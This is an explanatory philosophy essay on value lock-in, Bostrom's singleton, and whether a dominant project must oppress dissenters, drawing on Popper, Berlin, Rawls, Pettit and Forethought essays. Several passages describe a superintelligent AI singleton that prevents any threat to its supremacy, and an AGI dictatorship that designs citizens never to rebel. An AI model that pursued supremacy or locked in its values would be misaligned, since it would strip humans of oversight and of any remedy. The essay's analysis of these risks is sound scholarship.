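# Value lock-in by one dominant project, and whether it must oppress those who do not share it

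## What is the argument that one dominant project would oppress those who do not share it?

A wide-reaching project is an effort to shape the long-term future of all or most people according to one vision of what is good. Examples include a religion that hopes to convert the world, a world state with an official ideology, and an artificial intelligence built to pursue one set of values. A common objection is that such a project would have to oppress dissenters, and that advanced technology could make the oppression permanent. Dissenters here are people, living or not yet born, whose own vision of a good future conflicts with the project.

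The worry comes up in disputes about longtermism, the view that influencing the very long-term future is a key moral priority. The philosopher William MacAskill's defence of longtermism, *What We Owe the Future* (2022), discusses how one set of values might come to prevail for a very long time. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a review post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, points out that most of MacAskill's own examples of long-lasting values came about through conquest. It also complains that he and his movement have appointed themselves humanity's legislators without anyone's consent. MacAskill does not favour such conquests, and he opposes fixing a single set of values too early. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), a later post in the series, argues that this is not enough from someone who shows little sensitivity to people who seriously disagree with him over ends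 and means.

Whether the worry is sound depends partly on what would last and who would decide, and there is a technical term for each.

### Value lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of humanity's long-term future as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and is much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability. The uncertainty is measured from the viewpoint of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one, but who still treats the weather or the genes of future people as chance. A feature could therefore lock in without anybody noticing.

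Value lock-in applies the same test to values. Before the event, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. After it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also count cases where this lasts for millions of years rather than until the end of civilisation, provided that it substantially changes the value of the long-run future.

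Lock-in does not by definition involve oppression, so it takes an argument to show that one leads to the other. The definition of lock-in doesn't mention force. Human extinction is a lock-in event, and so is the departure of many independent groups into space in different directions, if it makes worldwide coordination permanently impossible. In that case, disunity would be locked in. The definition of value lock-in also covers only the values of people with power, so a fifth of humanity could disagree for a million years under complete value lock-in if they had no power. Value lock-in could also happen without any dissenters, if everyone came to agree.

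In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this definition because it requires saying for whom change is impossible, which is awkward if the beings in charge were built to dislike certain changes. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's best guess about society from the settled view of a thoughtful society that would still listen to a new argument but is unlikely to hear one that persuades it.

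MacAskill thinks their definition is the best available but prefers another term. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he objects that "lock-in" suggests a trap with no way out. In many of the cases that worry him, the people in power could change their minds and alter society, but never do. Defining lock-in as a state that persists does not help either, because a loose reading of "persists" includes too much and a strict one excludes a society stuck forever in a cycle of boom and bust. He also notes that "notable" and "significantly reduced" in the two-part test set no sharp threshold, so lock-in is the high end of a continuum.

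MacAskill calls this persistent path-dependence. An effect has it if history could easily have gone otherwise and the effect can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. He adds that the effect should predictably change how good the future is. His example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligent AI arrives. Either government might change a great deal over the centuries, yet which country became dominant could still matter in the very long run. The change of term does not lessen a dissenter's worry, since being able to relent makes rulers no better if they never will.

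### The singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nothing else could thwart. Bostrom also includes a world in which all advanced cultures have come to accept the same basic values, and one in which everybody follows a moral code that rewards those who keep it. But a government of the whole Earth is not a singleton if there are independent space colonies within reach.

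Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It may contain many different people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and they may elect those who run it. The term means that one decision-making body has final authority, however often it uses that authority. A singleton is therefore not the same as value lock-in. An elected world government might revise its values every generation, and several independent powers could lock in values without a singleton if each was secure in its own territory and fixed in its outlook.

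### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose humanity can settle other star systems, and 80% of people want to devote all reachable resources, including the Earth, to one kind of life, which they believe is the best possible. Another 15% want to stay on Earth, unaltered, and the remaining 5% want to leave and found something else. The 80% have a wide-reaching project, and everyone else is a dissenter.

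The argument then has five premises.

1. People disagree lastingly about which future is worth having.
2. The project needs everyone's conduct, or resources that others need for their own aims.
3. Dissenters will not give these freely.
4. So the project must force them, exclude them or remake them.
5. If its hold is permanent, neither they nor their successors have a remedy.

The conclusion is that the project oppresses those who do not share it, and that a permanent project does so permanently. The fourth premise is an inference from the first three, and it holds only if the project goes ahead without being scaled back. Defenders of the argument also assume, usually without saying so, that forcing, excluding or remaking people for the sake of a project oppresses them. This is open to dispute, since tax offices also force people and are not obviously oppressive.

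Nearly everyone values health, wealth and the freedom to run their own life, which seems to count against the first premise. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), argue that this agreement is shallow, because such goods are useful for almost any further purpose. Someone who thinks a good life consists in pleasure and someone who thinks it consists in getting what one wants both want hospitals today. With enough technology, the first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any wants left in it, which the second might regard as scarcely a life. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people have strong reasons to profess the morals of their neighbours. The president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890, when the church was under heavy federal pressure to give it up, and most Mormons now disapprove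 of it. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so their views would be close together now even if further reflection would drive them far apart.

This reasoning is speculative, and MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that much moral disagreement rests on disagreement about facts and might shrink as people learn more. But the first premise requires less than they argue for. It requires only that some people keep wanting a different future, and a 20% minority is more than enough.

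The second premise turns disagreement, which is harmless by itself, into conflict in one of two ways. Some projects need people to behave in a certain way. For example, a faith that requires universal worship fails if one village abstains. Other projects need resources. The 80% need the Earth, where the 15% live, and whatever star system the 5% had hoped to settle. They could tolerate any opinion among the dissenters and still be in their way, because they want *all* the resources. If they wanted only nearly all, they would have almost no quarrel with the 15%. Some values naturally demand all. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that if each further unit of resources is worth as much as the last, and later times count as much as earlier ones, then the main concern is presumably that most of the resources in space be used well. Forethought's essay on convergence describes the resulting clash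 as a fork. Two groups may work through a long list of shared improvements, but after that, pursuing a near-best future on one view can rule out a near-best future on the other.

The third premise depends heavily on the word "freely". In the example, the 80% ask the dissenters for the very thing that the dissenters' own vision consists of, so their refusal is not mere stubbornness. Still, a person might freely give up a claim in exchange for something she values more, or because somebody has convinced her, and wherever that happens the third premise is false.

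Where it is true, three courses remain. First, the 80% could force the 15% off the Earth or alter them against their will. Second, they could exclude the 5% by keeping them from ever launching a ship or by leaving them nowhere to land. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a dominant institution might stop people from settling uninhabited parts of space in order to keep its position. Third, the 80% could leave every living dissenter in peace but make sure that the dissenters' grandchildren want what the project wants. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill expects something close to this third course in a dictatorship with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The citizens would probably endorse the regime because their makers had designed them to, and the regime would not need to watch citizens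 who were certain never to rebel. This course is the hardest of the three to judge because eventually nobody would be left to complain.

The fifth premise is that a permanent hold on power would remove the usual remedies for bad rule. Bostrom lists several that operate in a world of many states: a state that ruins itself may fall behind its competitors or be invaded, its people may emigrate, inventions arrive from abroad, and the sight of better-run neighbours encourages reform or revolt. None of these would operate in a bad singleton, because it has no neighbours. He adds that a good singleton might deliberately keep a range of different societies within itself to reduce the danger. The premise is conditional, so it can be true even if no one could make a project's hold permanent. In that case, the earlier premises, if true, would still describe oppression of the ordinary kind that eventually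 ends.

### Scope, exclusivity, enforcement and permanence

The five premises fit some projects much better than others, because they depend on four features and a project can have some of these without the others. Scope is how many people and how much of the world the project covers. Exclusivity is how far its success rules out the success of other visions. Enforcement is the use or threat of force to secure what the project needs. Permanence is a very high probability that the project will last.

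The oppression argument has its full force only against a project with all four features: scope, exclusivity, enforcement and permanence. Scope and exclusivity produce the conflict in the second premise, enforcement is one of the ways of settling it in the fourth, and permanence is the condition in the fifth. A campaign to rid the world of malaria has the widest scope but almost no exclusivity. A monastery requires one way of life of its members but doesn't seek to impose it on anyone outside. A worldwide ban on weapons of mass destruction needs enforcement, possibly for ever, but leaves nearly every way of living open.

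Robert Nozick drew a related distinction between three kinds of utopian in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). An existential utopian wants a certain way of life to exist somewhere, so that those who wish to can live it. A missionary utopian hopes that everyone will come to live that way, but only by persuasion. An imperialistic utopian is prepared to force everyone to live that way. Only the imperialistic utopian has the kind of project the argument describes, one that is both universal and enforced.

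In *Subversive Innovation*, an essay on how to build new communities under hostile governments, the writer Max Borders guesses that most people who care about politics at all, even in the United States, are what Nozick called imperialistic utopians. He bases this guess on the tone of the media and calls his evidence anecdotal.

Nozick also sketched, in a footnote, how somebody might justify imposing a pattern of life forever. Suppose one pattern is best for everybody, including corrupt people, but corrupt people would never choose it. Suppose also that there is currently no way to turn people as they are into uncorrupted people. Then somebody would have to keep imposing the pattern without end. A person need not be cruel to accept this reasoning, only very confident about what is good and very pessimistic about other people.

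The 80% in the example could belong to either of Nozick's last two kinds. They want all reachable resources for one kind of life, but they might or might not use force to get them. They might begin as missionaries and send their best speakers to persuade the 15% and the 5%. If some dissenters listened carefully and still said no, the 80% would have to accept less than everything or stop relying on persuasion.

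## Why would a shared vision of the good need force to hold?

Persuasion may never convince everyone. The twentieth-century philosophers Karl Popper, Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls thought this was the normal result of trying to organise a whole society around one idea of the good, and each argued that force tends to follow. Popper argued that nobody can rebuild a whole society to a plan without silencing critics. Berlin held that good things conflict, so no plan can include them all. Rawls held that free people who reason well still reach different conclusions about how to live.

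### Planning a whole society

The ninth chapter of Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) attacks what he calls Utopian engineering, which rests on an argument that seems harmless. A rational action has an aim, and people must know their aim before they can choose the means. So a rational politician must decide what the ideal society is, at least in outline, before starting work. Popper's main example is Plato, whose philosopher-rulers would want a clean canvas. They would send everyone over the age of ten out of the city and bring up the remaining children themselves.

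Popper's first objection is that rebuilding a society to one design requires strong central rule by a few people, which is likely to end in dictatorship. Even a kind dictator has trouble finding out whether his measures work, because authoritarian rule discourages criticism. Rebuilding a whole society makes this harder, because the work will inconvenience many people for years. He must ignore many of their complaints and suppress the unreasonable ones, and he cannot do that without suppressing reasonable ones too. The more people have sacrificed for the plan, the harder it is for anyone in charge to admit it was a mistake. The work will also outlast him, and if his successors want something else, people may have suffered for nothing.

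All of this could happen even if everyone shared the same ideal. Popper discusses disagreement about the ideal itself in *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address in Brussels. He argues that science cannot choose between two ultimate ends, so people who want different ideal societies cannot always settle the matter by argument. Their dispute is partly like one between religions. A politician whose every step depends on the ideal cannot leave the question open, so he must "win over, or else crush" his rivals. Winning them over once is not enough, because the plan will take a long time, people's ideas will change along the way, and changing the aim halfway through would waste the work already done. He therefore has to stop people from changing their minds, which Popper thinks means stamping out, as far as possible, even the memory of competing ideals.

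Popper's alternative, piecemeal engineering, is to find the worst evils in society and fight them one institution at a time, for example through unemployment insurance, arbitration courts or better schools. People who suffer can say what is wrong, so it is easier to agree about evils than about ideals. A failed reform of one institution does limited damage, and the reformers learn from it. Popper grants that mechanical engineers plan whole factories on paper, but argues that they can do so only because they have already made and corrected many small mistakes.

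Piecemeal reform can still be ambitious. Popper wanted a minimum income for everyone and saw no reason why an international court and police force should fail. He objected to changing everything at once for the sake of a final picture of society. So a worldwide project can pass his test if its aim is limited.

Popper's arguments vary in strength. His claims about dictators and complaints are generalisations about how governments behave, and he writes only that dictatorship is "likely". They also depend partly on his view that the social knowledge needed for large-scale planning does not yet exist. A much better social science would weaken that objection, but it would not determine which ultimate end to choose.

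The argument about ends has a gap. Two groups that cannot settle a question by argument might vote, strike a bargain or live apart instead of fighting. Popper himself says that people whose interests clash can reach a reasonable compromise. He thinks the Utopian cannot do so because, on the Utopian's own theory, politics is rational only when it serves a fixed final aim. That fairly describes the 80% who want every reachable resource for one kind of life, but not a movement that would be content with half, or one that expects to revise its aim as it learns.

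Popper also uses the word "violence" broadly. He includes propaganda in it, and he thinks even gentle persuasion is likely to produce violence if the persuaders are certain they are right. He points out that religions of love have fought many wars. He considers persuasion safe only in a discussion where each side might be convinced by the other. On this view, Nozick's missionary utopian, who tries to convert everyone but never forces anyone, is already dangerous. But the more the word "violence" covers, the less a project's need for violence shows that it must oppress people. If the 80% need only a relentless advertising campaign, most people would sooner call that a nuisance than oppression.

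### When good things conflict

Berlin thought that even if everyone agreed about which things are good, there would still be no perfect society to aim at. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, a 1988 lecture, he described a belief, which he traced to Plato, that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. Berlin denied that they fit together. Reading Machiavelli had persuaded him that the humility of a good Christian and the hardness that keeps a republic strong are both real virtues, but that no society can have both in full. Similarly, complete liberty for the strong leaves the weak in their power, and strict justice leaves no room for mercy. Whatever people choose, they lose something of real value, so Berlin called the idea of a perfect whole incoherent as well as unattainable.

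Austin Spizzirri makes the point more formally in *The Specification Trap* (2026), a preprint about artificial intelligence. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. If liberty and equality have no common measure, some pairs of outcomes can't be ranked this way, and no utility function can completely represent human values. One could instead score each value separately and discard an outcome only if another does at least as well on every value and better on one. Suppose one society scores 3 for liberty and 1 for equality, a second scores 1 and 3, and a third scores 1 and 1. This method discards the third but can't rank the first two, and anyone who has to act must still pick one of them. Spizzirri concludes that there are no correct weights for an AI system to find. His argument depends on Berlin's account of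 values, which many philosophers dispute.

Choosing between goods does not by itself require force, since even a person living alone has to do it. But Berlin's account implies that if the two remaining societies are both defensible, someone who prefers the equal one to the free one has not made an error that more education would correct. A project that chooses liberty may therefore never persuade her.

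The evidence for such deep conflict is mostly the variety of human ideals. An essay in The New York Review of Books calls pluralism a "faith" with sources in anthropology, the history of art and the history of the family, and observes that the ideals of the monk and the soldier seem incurably at odds. This variety shows how much people have disagreed, but not that both sides were right about what is valuable.

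Berlin's view also does not imply that people should be free to choose for themselves. An essay in Azure (2006) argues that he confuses pluralism with liberalism, and the two do differ. If liberty and order cannot be ranked, a ruler who chooses order for everyone has made no mistake about values either. Berlin's argument refutes a ruler who claims to offer a perfect society, but a different argument is needed against one who admits that his society will lack some good things and imposes it anyway.

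Berlin's other argument concerns people who *do* believe in a perfect solution. If a project would make humanity just and happy for ever, he says, no sacrifice seems too great. Suppose a project takes all of one generation's happiness and then gives each later generation a gain worth 1% of that loss. The gains equal the loss after 100 generations. If the project has only a one in ten chance of working, the expected gains equal the loss after 1,000. Someone who expects humanity to last millions of years could therefore doubt that the project will work and still think the sacrifice is justified.

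The calculation assumes that a gain to some people can make up for any loss to others. Popper rejects this, saying that nobody should balance one person's misery against another's happiness or sacrifice one generation for later ones. A pacifist sect might believe just as firmly in a coming paradise and never harm anyone to bring it closer. So belief in a final solution is dangerous in people who accept the trade-off and think that harming somebody would help. Berlin's advice, which is close to Popper's, was to settle for compromises between values and to prevent the worst suffering first.

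### Free institutions and a single doctrine

Rawls's argument applies even to a mild and well-meaning majority. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he uses "comprehensive doctrine" for a view about what is valuable in life as a whole, such as Catholicism or utilitarianism, and he treats the existence of many conflicting doctrines as a permanent condition of democracy. In a later essay, *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, he describes a variety of reasonable doctrines as the "normal result" of free institutions. He calls this reasonable pluralism, to distinguish it from disagreement due only to ignorance or selfishness.

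He explains it by what he calls the burdens of judgment, the ordinary difficulties honest people face in thinking about hard questions. The evidence is complicated and conflicting. People who agree on what matters may still weigh it differently. Many important concepts are vague at the edges, and how a person applies them depends on the life she has led. There are often good reasons on both sides. And, as Berlin had argued, no society has room for every value. These difficulties don't involve stupidity or bad faith, and they persist even when people can discuss things freely.

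Rawls concludes from this that a society can keep all its members committed to one comprehensive doctrine only by using state power oppressively, which he calls the fact of oppression. He says in *Justice as Fairness* (2001) that this is as true of a liberal philosophy of life as of the Christianity of Aquinas or Luther. This corrected his earlier book, *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which had described a just society whose citizens all accepted the same doctrine. He came to think that the freedoms of such a society would break up that agreement.

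Rawls's claim that free societies do not stay united around one view of the good is empirical, and his evidence is the history of religion and politics since the Reformation. A free society whose members all happen to agree for a thousand years is logically possible. If free institutions always produce disagreement in the end, then a society that stays united for centuries cannot have had free institutions. But a society can lack free institutions without a government that crushes heretics. Its people might live in isolation and never meet another way of thinking, or somebody might have designed them to agree. To conclude that the state must oppress people, Rawls needs the further premise that large modern societies have no other way of keeping everyone in agreement. That has been a safe assumption so far, but it would be less safe if a regime could make citizens who never wanted to disagree,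 a possibility MacAskill raises for a dictatorship with AGI.

Rawls's claim is also about a society in which everyone holds the same doctrine and goes on holding it. Many projects could dominate without that unanimity. A majority religion can shape a country's holidays, schools and buildings while a tenth of the population ignores it. In the example, the 80% could take control of nearly all reachable resources and leave the other 20% to believe whatever they like. The fact of oppression gives no reason to think that the 80% would have to convert anyone.

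Rawls has a separate objection that does apply to them. Citizens are born into a political society and usually leave it only by dying, and its laws have force behind them. In a democracy that force belongs to all citizens equally. Rawls therefore thinks it unreasonable for some citizens to use that force to impose their own doctrine on the rest in constitutional matters, even if the doctrine is true. His example is the teaching that there is no salvation outside the church. A believer can still think it true and accept that the state should not enforce it.

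Rawls also distinguishes two ways an order might last. Enough persuasion and punishment might keep people in line, or people who grow up under the order might support it for reasons of their own. Only the second counts for him, so a constitution that gives every star system to the 80% would fail his test even if nobody ever rebelled.

That claim is about what makes power legitimate and no longer depends on how people behave. It does not rule out a project that grows through gifts, example and private purchase. Gerald Gaus, in *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, argues that free reasoning also divides people over most political questions, so Rawls's own shared principles face the same problem.

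### Would better reasoning end the disagreement?

The burdens of judgment are partly limits of human thinking, and perhaps better thinkers would agree. If they did, the first premise of the oppression argument, that the disagreement lasts, would be false. Forethought's essay on convergence, which considers this possibility at length, reports that a surprising number of early readers thought even a global dictator might well bring about an excellent future, because under the right conditions he would work out what is good and want to pursue it.

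Moorhouse and MacAskill see grounds for optimism. Superintelligent advisers could settle many of the factual disputes that lie behind moral ones, and correct errors of reasoning that people would admit once shown. The essay quotes Bostrom's suggestion that the best human philosophers can barely do philosophy at all, like dogs walking on their hind legs. A person with such advisers could see where millions of years of reflection would lead from many starting points.

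Wealth might also help, because people's wants for themselves tend to run out faster than their wish to do good. Someone a million times richer might spend most of the extra money on others. Over a long period, patient people would also come to own more because they save, and people who care about future generations tend to be patient. Moral views have already changed a lot. In surveys, people put less weight on tradition and more on self-expression as their countries industrialise. Most dictatorships now at least pretend to be democracies.

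The essay has a reply to each of these. People may choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do, or may not want to act on the conclusions a wiser version of themselves would reach. The very rich are not obviously more generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn around $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away roughly $50 billion a year, about 6% of that return. Patient savers may be saving to promote a bad ideology.

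The spread of liberal values may owe more to who industrialised first and who won the Second World War than to better reasoning. It may also have depended on the economy's need for educated workers, which advanced AI could end. Much past progress happened because mistreated people campaigned for themselves. Farmed animals cannot do this, and factory farms now slaughter tens of billions of land animals a year.

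The main argument against convergence applies under both standard views about the status of morality. One of them, moral realism, holds that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anybody thinks. If so, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue, the truth may well be strange, even alien, to most people. On one theory, anyone who believes that an act is wrong has some motive not to do it. People might then prefer not to find out the truth, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. On the rival theory, people can hold a moral belief without being motivated by it, so they might learn the truth and carry on as before. Realism therefore makes shared moral belief more likely, but shared belief would not be enough for people to converge on the same goals.

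Moral anti-realism denies that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or wants. The essay concentrates on subjectivism, the view that what is best, relative to a given person, depends on her own preferences or on those she would have after ideal reflection. People start with different preferences and also differ in how they think they should reflect, such as how much to trust a first intuition, how much to value a simple theory, and how far to let an argument change their initial views. No fact independent of them makes one method right, so there is little reason to expect them all to end up with the same preferences.

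Two classical utilitarians, who agree that only pleasure and suffering matter, might still disagree about which experiences are most pleasant and which kinds of brain or computer best produce them. If they did, they would build very different things with the resources of a galaxy.

The anti-realist half is more convincing. The realist half relies on a guess that the truth would be alien, and on a few examples of people avoiding uncomfortable lectures, which do not show that they could avoid the truth forever. Moorhouse and MacAskill also set a very high standard for agreement, because they think only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the possible value. If a wider range would do, near-agreement might be enough for peace. They are less gloomy than this may suggest, because they think a minority with the right values could bargain with everyone else. MacAskill once put the expected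 value of the future, if humanity survives, at under 1% of what it could be, but now puts it at 5% to 10%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people will converge on the *right* values, which is a slightly different question from whether anyone must be oppressed. A world that agreed on the wrong values would have no dissenters to oppress, though it might be a terrible world. And agreement that would take a million years of thought does not help the people who disagree now. The essay gives the example of trying to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. He might eventually see the point, but imposing a privacy law on him before then would still be coercion. Berlin warned against this in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), where he described rulers who bully people in the name of what their "real" selves want.

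### Visions without a blueprint

Defenders of utopian thinking accept much of this but reply that it applies to only one kind of utopia. Lyman Tower Sargent, a political scientist and historian of utopian writing, argues in *In Defense of Utopia* (2006) that the hope for a better life is central to being human, and that utopias become dangerous when that hope becomes distorted or the powerful capture it for their own purposes. He grants that this has happened often, through both religion and ideology. He concludes that people should choose utopia anyway, because without such visions they lose hope.

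Barbara Goodwin and Keith Taylor, in *The Politics of Utopia* (1982), treat utopian writing as a form of political theory. A detailed picture of another society helps readers notice what is wrong with their own, and can do so even if nobody tries to build that society.

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright went further and looked for pieces of a better society that already exist. *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010) discusses the city budget of Porto Alegre, Brazil, which residents' assemblies helped to set, and the worker-owned Mondragón cooperatives in Spain. Wright asked whether each proposal was desirable, whether it would work, and whether existing societies could achieve it. He treated his vision as a direction for change and expected people to alter it as they learned from the experiments.

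This is closer to Popper than it may look. Popper says that he does not criticise political ideals as such, and his piecemeal engineer is allowed to have an ideal society in mind. He and Wright still disagree about whether reformers should work towards a distant ideal. Popper advises them to deal with the evils in front of them instead, while Wright thought that reforms without a direction would leave the causes of those evils in place.

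MacAskill takes a position between them in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He agrees that utopianism has a bad record, since most past ideal societies now look unpleasant, and he expects that any utopia designed today would look abhorrent to wiser descendants. But he doubts that piecemeal reform is enough when superintelligent AI arrives and brings many enormous problems at once. Someone would have to choose between speeding AI up to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to become wiser first, and a list of urgent evils does not settle that choice. He would rather aim for a good intermediate position than for a final destination.

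The defenders are right that a vision does not by itself require force. The case against the 80% was that they wanted everything and refused to revise their aim, and people can have a hopeful picture of the future without doing either. But Sargent's point about the powerful also counts against his own side. The people who first imagine a better society may only want to invite others into it, but they may have no say over who takes up the idea later. Small experiments give some protection. A resident of Porto Alegre who disliked the assemblies could vote for a mayor who would end them, and a worker who disliked the cooperative could look for another job.

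## Can a project dominate without oppressing anyone?

A way of life can become almost universal without anyone threatening the people who prefer another. A language, for example, may die out because parents, one family after another, bring up their children in a more useful one. According to the oppression argument, a project *must* force, exclude or remake dissenters to prevail. If the 80% could take over the future without doing any of these things, the argument would not hold for every dominant project, though it might still hold for most of them.

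### Prevailing without threats

The 80% would probably start with persuasion, and how much freedom that leaves the dissenters depends on how they do it. In *Domination and Subordination*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) defines interference as removing one of another agent's options, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Honest argument is therefore not interference. But misrepresentation includes manipulating how someone perceives an option, so a campaign can interfere with people without threatening them.

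Suppose the 80% win over four in every five of the 15% by honest argument. The converts have lost nothing that they still value. The remaining 3%, who still want to stay on Earth unaltered, have lost most of the people who kept their schools and festivals going. They may be miserable about it, but nobody was obliged to keep agreeing with them. They would have a stronger complaint if the 80% had used the kind of idea that Forethought's essay on convergence compares to a black hole. Merely considering such an idea makes a person very likely to adopt it, and the idea then discourages her from changing her mind again. Someone could spread it without lying and still bypass the judgement of everyone who heard it.

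A project can also grow without converting anybody. Patient people save more, and MacAskill and Moorhouse add in the same essay that people who care about future generations might choose to have more children. Suppose a patient group starts with 1% of the world's wealth, which grows by 5% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%. The group owns half of everything after about 240 years and 99% after about 480. Nobody has taken anything from the others, who are by then more than a million times richer than when they started. But their share has fallen to 1%, which matters for things that do not grow with the economy, such as land or reachable star systems. If those go to auction, the others can expect to get about 1% of them. In practice, few fortunes survive five centuries of taxes, wars and heirs who spend the money. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that slow growth will come too late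 if people make the major decisions soon and those decisions last.

Network effects work faster. Something has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it, as with a telephone or a language. Ways of life can have network effects too. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz observes that nobody can practise monogamy alone, because it needs a culture that recognises it and institutions that support it. If nearly everyone alters their body, there may eventually be no doctor who knows how to treat an unaltered person. Each person who switches makes it harder for the next to refuse, even if nobody intends this and many would have preferred the old way.

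Such choices are often reversible today. Someone who moved to the city for work, for example, can go home. MacAskill, in Forethought's essay on path-dependence, imagines communities that put strong social pressure on people to modify their own minds so that they feel an unshakeable abhorrence for views their neighbours dislike. A dissenter who gave in to this pressure would not want to undo the change.

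Buying is the most orderly route to dominance. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a multi-millionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. A museum and a few sentimental owners refuse to sell, but he might acquire most of the coins with a small fraction of the world's wealth, and every collector who sells is glad to. This is harmless because nobody needs a Roman coin. If the 80% bought every river that feeds the valley where the 15% live, each seller might be equally pleased, but the 15% would lose their water without having taken part in any of the sales.

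Nozick defended property rights as strongly as any philosopher, but *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* rules out acquiring all the drinkable water in the world, even through individually legitimate purchases, if this leaves others worse off than they would have been if nobody owned the water. Pettit (2006), in *Freedom in the Market*, also argues for limits on property and exchange, but from very different premises and without concluding that property is theft.

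Nobody owns other star systems yet, so there is no one to buy them from. MacAskill considers a "finders keepers" rule, under which the groups with the most power when settlement begins could take essentially everything and hold it indefinitely. He thinks that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light. Others might therefore claim every system before the 5% had decided where to go.

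### Three standards of oppression

Suppose the 80% have prevailed by these means. They own every other star system. The 15% live undisturbed on a large part of the Earth, which a council of the 80% owns and could take back at any time but never does. The 5% have built a ship, and nobody tries to stop them from launching it, but they own no place to land.

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin defined negative liberty as the area within which a person can act without others obstructing him. By this standard, nobody is oppressing the 15%. The 5% are equally free until they reach a planet and its owners turn them away. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Capitalism, Freedom and the Proletariat* (1979) that private property always restricts the freedom of people who do not own it, because someone will stop them if they try to use it. So even if the 80% acquired the galaxy without threatening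 anyone, they would have to threaten the 5% to keep them off it. A defender of property may reply that turning away trespassers is no more oppressive than locking a front door. That is a good reply when other places are available, but none would be if the 80% owned the whole galaxy.

Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) starts from the case of a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. By Berlin's standard the slave has a good deal of freedom, although he acts only with his master's permission. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, Pettit traces the opposing view to the Romans, who thought that having a master made a person unfree, however gentle the master was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry adds the example of a slave who gradually learns to read his master's moods and so is interfered with less and less. If freedom is only the absence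 of interference, he becomes freer as he gets better at keeping his master happy.

Pettit calls the slave's condition domination. A person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere in their choices more or less at will, even if that power is never used. On this view, the 15% are unfree, much like the American colonists. Joseph Priestley wrote of the colonists in 1769 that if the people of England could make them pay one penny, they could make them pay their last.

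Pettit thinks citizens need only enough protection to look each other in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere with their basic liberties. A farmer among the 15% has such a reason whenever she wants to criticise the council. She would no longer have that reason if an independent court would uphold her people's right to the land, even though the 80% would own just as many stars as before. A project's dominance in size is therefore different from domination.

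According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics think Pettit has merely found a new way to describe secure non-interference. They might ask what the court would add if the council were certain never to evict anyone. Pettit answers that people with a kinder master still have a master. The disagreement matters little in practice for human rulers, because their kindness is never certain.

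A more troublesome objection is that people can be free from domination and still have little choice in how they live. On one account of domination, power is not arbitrary if publicly known rules reliably control it, so a regime could regulate every detail of people's lives through such rules and dominate nobody. On a rival account, the people subject to a power must share control of it. The 15% would then need a say in the council as well as title to their land, but people can share control of a government and still have very few ways to live.

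Raz's standard addresses that problem. He held that an autonomous life requires suitable mental abilities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. He imagined a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to survive, and who can decide only things like whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear. Nobody interferes with him or has power over him, and he makes choices all day, but his range of options is inadequate. The variety of options matters more than their number. Raz remarked that a choice between hundreds of identical houses on identical sites is no choice compared with one between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs.

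The 15% have farms, cities, trades and families, so they are free on Raz's account of options and on Berlin's account of interference, but not on Pettit's. The 5% face interference wherever they try to land, but Raz may count their options as adequate if they can live decently among the 15%, because he does not require that a person have the option she wants most. If the 80% took the Earth as well, all of the millions of inhabited star systems would offer the same life. On Raz's account, even children of the 80% who loved that life would then lack an adequate range of options.

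Controlling most of the future does not by itself violate any of the three standards. If the 15% had a secure title to their land and a share in any power over it, and the 5% had a few thousand stars, the 80% could control nearly everything else and still meet all three. It is therefore too strong to say that dominant projects in general necessarily oppress people, though the claim is much more plausible for a project whose members want every star.

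### Leaving when there is nowhere to go

People often defend a demanding community by pointing out that its members can leave. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume rejected a similar defence of governments, that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and can leave only by leaping into the sea. He also doubted that a poor artisan who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has a free choice to emigrate.

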